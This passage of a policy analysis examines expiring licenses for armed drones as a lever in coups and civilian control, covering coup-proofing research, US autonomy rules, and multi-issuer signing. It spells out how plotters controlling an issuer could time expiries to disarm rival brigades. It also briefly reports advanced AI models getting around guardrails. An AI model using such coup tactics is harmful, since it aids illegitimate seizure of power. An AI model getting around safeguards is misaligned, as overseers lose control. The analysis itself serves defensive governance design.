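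A plotter could avoid failed renewals by signing shorter licenses. From 30 January, the issuer would approve every request but make no license last beyond noon on 1 March, the day of the coup. A drone that renewed on 9 February would get 20 days instead of 30, and one that renewed on 19 February would get 10. All 200 drones would then stop at the same time. The end dates would be the only clue beforehand, so the plan would work only if nobody read them.

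Licenses that last 24 hours would suit the plotters much better. If the drones renew every 12 hours and the issuer stops signing at 6 a.m. on 1 March, the first drones stop at 6 p.m. and the last by 6 a.m. on 2 March, so everyone who depends on the issuer is disarmed for the second day. The rivals still have 12 hours at full strength, which might be when the coup is decided. If the plotters stop signing a day earlier, no rival drone works at dawn on 1 March, and the only warning is a day of failed renewals, which a technician could easily blame on the server.

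A president who already controls the issuer and plans to stay in office illegally has more time to prepare than officers plotting in secret. The president could move distrusted brigades from 30-day to 24-hour licenses a year in advance and call it protection against theft. The brigades would find it hard to object because short license terms do protect against theft.

### Choosing which units to disarm

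If the plotters had to refuse renewal to everyone, they would ground their own drones too. Both sides would fight with their remaining equipment, and the eight rival brigades would still outnumber the two friendly ones four to one.

Individual licenses solve this problem for the plotters. If each license also carries its drone's ID number, a rival can't use licenses passed on by a friendly brigade. Shared radio keys are less selective because, even if the plotters gave the new key only to their supporters, any supporter who changed sides could copy it into a rival's radios.

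The plotters also have to know who their rivals are. If they cut off a brigade that would have stayed neutral, they give its commander a grievance and evidence of the plot. If they renew the licenses of a brigade they wrongly trust, it can use its drones against them.

The issuer could reduce the guesswork by telling every commander to stay in barracks or lose renewal, then refusing only those who moved. But this threat would reveal the plot, and a commander who expects to lose the drones in 20 days has a reason to use them now. With 24-hour licenses, the wait could be as short as 12 hours, which leaves commanders less time to organize resistance but may also push them to act at once.

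The threat to refuse renewal would be most useful after a successful coup. A ruler who still controlled the issuer could deny any brigade its next renewal, month after month, and would no longer have to win within two days. But commanders would also have months to find a workaround, so the ruler's control over them would last only until they found one and dared to use it.

### Rival forces that depend on the same issuer

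Rulers who fear their own armies often try to ensure that no single force can overthrow them, a practice called coup-proofing. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-proofing*, described how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria relied on groups with special loyalties to the ruler, built militaries parallel to the regular army, and set up internal security agencies. They also encouraged expertise in the regular army and paid for all these forces. Quinlivan noted that spending money and effort on protecting a regime reduces a country's military power.

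Parallel forces are meant to block one another, a strategy usually called counterbalancing. If the army moves against the palace, a separate guard can resist. Powell (2017) described such forces as "mutually suspicious" and cited several studies, including one by Erica De Bruin from the same year, as evidence that they can make coups less likely. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) described counterbalancing as a way to make it harder for plotters to coordinate. They argued that the best defense against a coup depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers are behind it.

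The evidence on coup-proofing is mixed. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and helps rulers stay in power longer, but that the general risk of a coup stays high. These findings could both be right if rival forces help a ruler survive without making officers less willing to attempt a coup.

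Counterbalancing works only if the second force can still fight when the first one rebels. Suppose plotters in an army have to stop a palace guard and an armed police force, and have a 20% chance of stopping each. If those chances are independent, the plotters have a 4% chance of stopping both. But if both forces depend on one license server, and the plotters have a 20% chance of taking control of it, their chance of stopping both rises to at least 20%. The guard and the police may still distrust the army, but that doesn't protect the ruler if the plotters can disable them both through the server.

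A shared issuer also weakens the protection that Albrecht and Eibl described. If the plotters can let the guard's licenses expire, they don't have to coordinate with its officers.

Giving each force its own license issuer would restore the balance, but the guard could not lend the army a drone without arranging a license, and a mutinous guard could keep renewing its own licenses. The way rulers divide their forces could also weaken them. Powell noted that coup-proofing becomes a problem when a leader is reluctant to send the protecting force away from the capital. Similarly, if a leader gives short licenses to a distrusted brigade, that brigade's equipment becomes the most likely to stop working when contact is lost at the front.

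### Renewal as a civilian check

An elected government could also stop a rogue unit by refusing to renew its certificates or licenses. The US Constitution places a similar but slower limit on money by forbidding Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Elected representatives can therefore restrain the army by not renewing its funding, without giving an order that soldiers might disobey.

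Suppose a brigade seizes a distant province. The mutineers can block a shutdown command by switching off outside communications, but their licenses will still expire. Unless they find a way around the check, their drones will stop flying after 30 days without anyone having to fight them. The government can also offer new licenses to soldiers who return to duty.

Long licenses expire too slowly to help either the government or the plotters in a quick coup. A 30-day license would not stop a brigade that took the capital in two days, but a 24-hour license might. Any license short enough to help a government defeat a coup could also help whoever controls renewal to stage one.

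The same arithmetic applies to an elected government facing a rebellion. If one brigade in ten rebels, the government has nine to fight it with and hardly needs to withhold renewal. If six rebel, the government has four, and letting the rebels' licenses lapse would even the sides if a third of the rebels' strength depended on them. Withholding renewal would therefore help an elected government most when it has lost the loyalty of about half its army.

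Expiry can also limit the damage from a machine that goes wrong. Suppose an armed underwater drone can stay at sea for 42 days, its radio fails on the first day, and it begins to mistake fishing boats for warships. If it checks a seven-day license while it runs, it stops hunting after a week at most. The license does not protect a boat that comes within range on the second day, so there must still be a faster way to stop the drone. A seven-day license also adds no protection on a small flying drone whose battery lasts half an hour.

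According to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Trump administration became more cautious about AI in June 2026 partly because advanced models had in some cases gotten around their guardrails. A model that can get around one safeguard might also get around a license check on the same computer, so a check in separate hardware would be safer.

A government could also require new tests before each renewal. Wood and Hamilton (2026) explained in *Winning by the Rules* that small changes in a model's training can change its behavior significantly, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. Regular tests would catch some of those changes. But if a license lasted 30 days and the tests took 45, even a system that would pass would expire before its results arrived.

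The hardest problem is deciding which unit is rogue. After a disputed election, two people may claim to be president, and each may order the issuer to cut off the other's supporters. The White House's June order defines the chain of command partly by its "lawful objective", but the officials who run a license server might have only hours to decide whose objective was lawful. A wrong choice could help the side that lost the election keep power. The civilian check therefore depends on a sound procedure for deciding who may refuse renewal.

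### American rules on deactivating autonomous weapons

American policy already requires that people be able to turn off autonomous weapons, though not through expiring licenses. The main rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It requires "clear procedures for trained operators" to activate and deactivate a system's functions, according to the text that the think tank CNAS (2023) published with comments. The summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* adds that humans must be able to intervene if a weapon begins to behave in unintended ways.

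These rules give the off switch to the weapon's operators. They are the right people to have it when the weapon malfunctions, because they will probably notice first. If the operators have rebelled, the switch is no help, and it would be useful for an outside authority to be able to withhold renewal.

The rules may change soon. The June order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. No updated version seems to be public, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described revision as a proposed remedy and used the existing review process as their main example. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that chooses targets should itself count as a weapon system, which could extend the off-switch requirement to AI models far from any drone.

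Congress has considered stricter requirements. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft that would require every such system to have a method of intervention or termination, have a fail-safe way to return to manual control, and keep records of how it selected targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The annual defense bill had not become law as of 8 December, the date on a draft of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

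A license could meet the Senate committee's demand for a method of termination only if it expired soon enough to stop the system in time. The records might be more useful to a civilian authority, which could read them before deciding whether to renew the license.

### If an enemy destroys the issuer

A single issuer is a weak point even if everyone in the army is loyal, because an enemy that destroys it can disarm the whole force without attacking any drones. The army would have as long to replace the issuer as it would after a refusal to renew. The first drones would stop after 12 hours with the 24-hour licenses, or after 20 days with the 30-day ones.

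Relying on a single building to renew certificates could also make a war more likely. An enemy that would need months to find and destroy 200 drones might be tempted to attack if it could disable them all by destroying that building.

Plotters who can't take control of the issuer could destroy it instead. If they had stored a few months of licenses for their own brigades, their drones would keep flying after everyone else's licenses expired. The army would have to prevent such hoarding, even though a stock of spare licenses is one of the best protections against losing the issuer.

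A second site with a copy of the signing key would keep the army's drones working if a missile hit the first, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the key and plotters another office to infiltrate. The benefit depends on whether either site can issue renewals alone or needs the other's agreement.

### Dividing the power among three issuers

Suppose an army has three issuers, and each wrongly refuses a legitimate renewal with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The army can choose how many have to sign:

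- **Any one can renew.** The license lapses only if all three refuse, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.
- **Two must agree.** It lapses if two or three refuse, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.
- **All three must agree.** It lapses if even one refuses, with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

Now suppose the request comes from a rogue unit or a thief, and each issuer wrongly approves it with probability 0.1. The order reverses, because the chance of a wrongful approval is 0.271 when any one issuer can renew and 0.001 when all three must agree.

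The last column below gives the chance that an enemy stops renewal by attacking the issuers, if it destroys each with probability 0.5.

| Who has to sign | Wrongful lapse | Wrongful approval | Enemy stops renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single issuer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Any one of three | 0.001 | 0.271 | 0.125 |
| Any two of three | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.001 | 0.875 |

Requiring two of three issuers to approve a renewal produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than relying on a single issuer, and is no worse under attack. Whether it is better than letting any one issuer renew alone depends on how often thieves and rebels ask. If they make one request in 1,000, requiring a second signature causes about 27 more wrongful lapses per 1,000 requests and prevents, on average, about a quarter of a wrongful approval. The second signature is therefore worth requiring only if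 a wrongful approval does more than 111 times as much harm as a wrongful lapse. Approving a brigade marching on the capital could do that much harm, but approving one stolen reconnaissance drone probably would not.

The calculation assumes that the issuers make mistakes independently. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that one person orders all three to refuse renewal and they obey. The chance of a wrongful lapse then rises from 0.1% to 5.1% if any one issuer can renew, and from 2.8% to 7.7% if two must agree. Three offices that report to the same minister therefore provide little protection against an order from that minister.

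An army can also divide its equipment among providers instead of dividing the signatures. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If three providers each supply a third of the drones, and each independently refuses with probability 0.1, the army loses a tenth of its drones on average, the same as with one provider. Its chance of losing all of them falls from 10% to 0.1%, but its chance of losing at least a third rises from 10% to 27.1%.

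### Other safeguards, and what a thief gains from them

Most safeguards against a dishonest issuer make it harder to disable stolen equipment, in the ways described below, but none of them makes a difference at first. A drone stolen the day after it renewed a 30-day license has 29 days left with or without these safeguards, unless somebody can revoke the license.

| Safeguard | How it limits an issuer | Cost if someone steals a drone |
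|---|---|---|
| Issuers under separate authorities, any two of three to renew | Two have to refuse | Two have to learn of the theft before the next renewal |
| Keys held by the user | Nobody outside can refuse | A thief who also takes the key can renew the drone |
| Reduced function after expiry | The unit keeps some abilities | So does the thief |
| Visible time remaining | The unit sees a lapse coming | The thief knows how long the drone will work |
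| Public renewal records | Outsiders can see who has been cut off | The thief can see whether the issuer has reacted |

**Separate authorities.** A country could give its defense ministry, a court and a legislative committee one signing key each. This works only if no single person can dismiss or command all three. It is also easier with long licenses. With 200 drones on 24-hour licenses, renewed twice a day, each authority would receive 400 requests a day and would almost certainly let a computer approve them, so the court's signature would be weak evidence that a judge had agreed.

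If an army holds the renewal keys for its own weapons, the effect depends on who in the army holds them. If headquarters holds the key, a foreign supplier can't disarm the army, but a general at headquarters can. If each brigade holds its own key, headquarters can't disarm a loyal brigade, and the government can't disarm a rebellious one. A compromise is to give each brigade a signing key whose own certificate expires after 90 days. Since every certificate in the chain has to be valid, a rebel brigade or a thief with that key could keep drones flying for at most 90 days.

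Designers could let a drone fly, film and return to base after its certificate expires, but block it from releasing weapons. A patrol would then keep its view of the enemy if a clerical mistake let the certificate lapse. This wouldn't protect a brigade if coup plotters withheld renewal to disarm it. Allowing the drone to use weapons only near its own base would protect the brigade better, but a thief could also use the weapons there, and the rule depends on a position signal that an enemy can jam or fake.

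**Visible time remaining.** Showing the time left on each license is the cheapest protection on the list and the best defense against a plotter who signs short licenses. A 30-day license renewed every 10 days should never have less than 20 days left. If each drone raises an alarm below that limit, the plot for 1 March triggers the first alarms around 10 February, even though no renewal has failed. With 24-hour licenses renewed every 12 hours, the same alarm gives at most 12 hours' warning. The alarm should also go to somebody outside the unit, because a soldier who sees it may assume the issuer has already noticed.

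**Public renewal records.** Issuers of web certificates already list them in public logs so that outsiders can spot any that should not have been issued. An army would need to spot missing licenses, which requires a second list showing when each unit's renewals are due. With both lists, anyone could see that eight brigades had received nothing since 30 January while two had renewed as usual. Neutral commanders would struggle to explain that pattern as an accident.

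No army is likely to publish these lists, because an enemy could use them to count its drones and notice which brigades had lost contact. The army could instead give them to a court and a legislative committee. They would see the pattern, and a thief would not learn from a missing entry that the army had discovered the theft.
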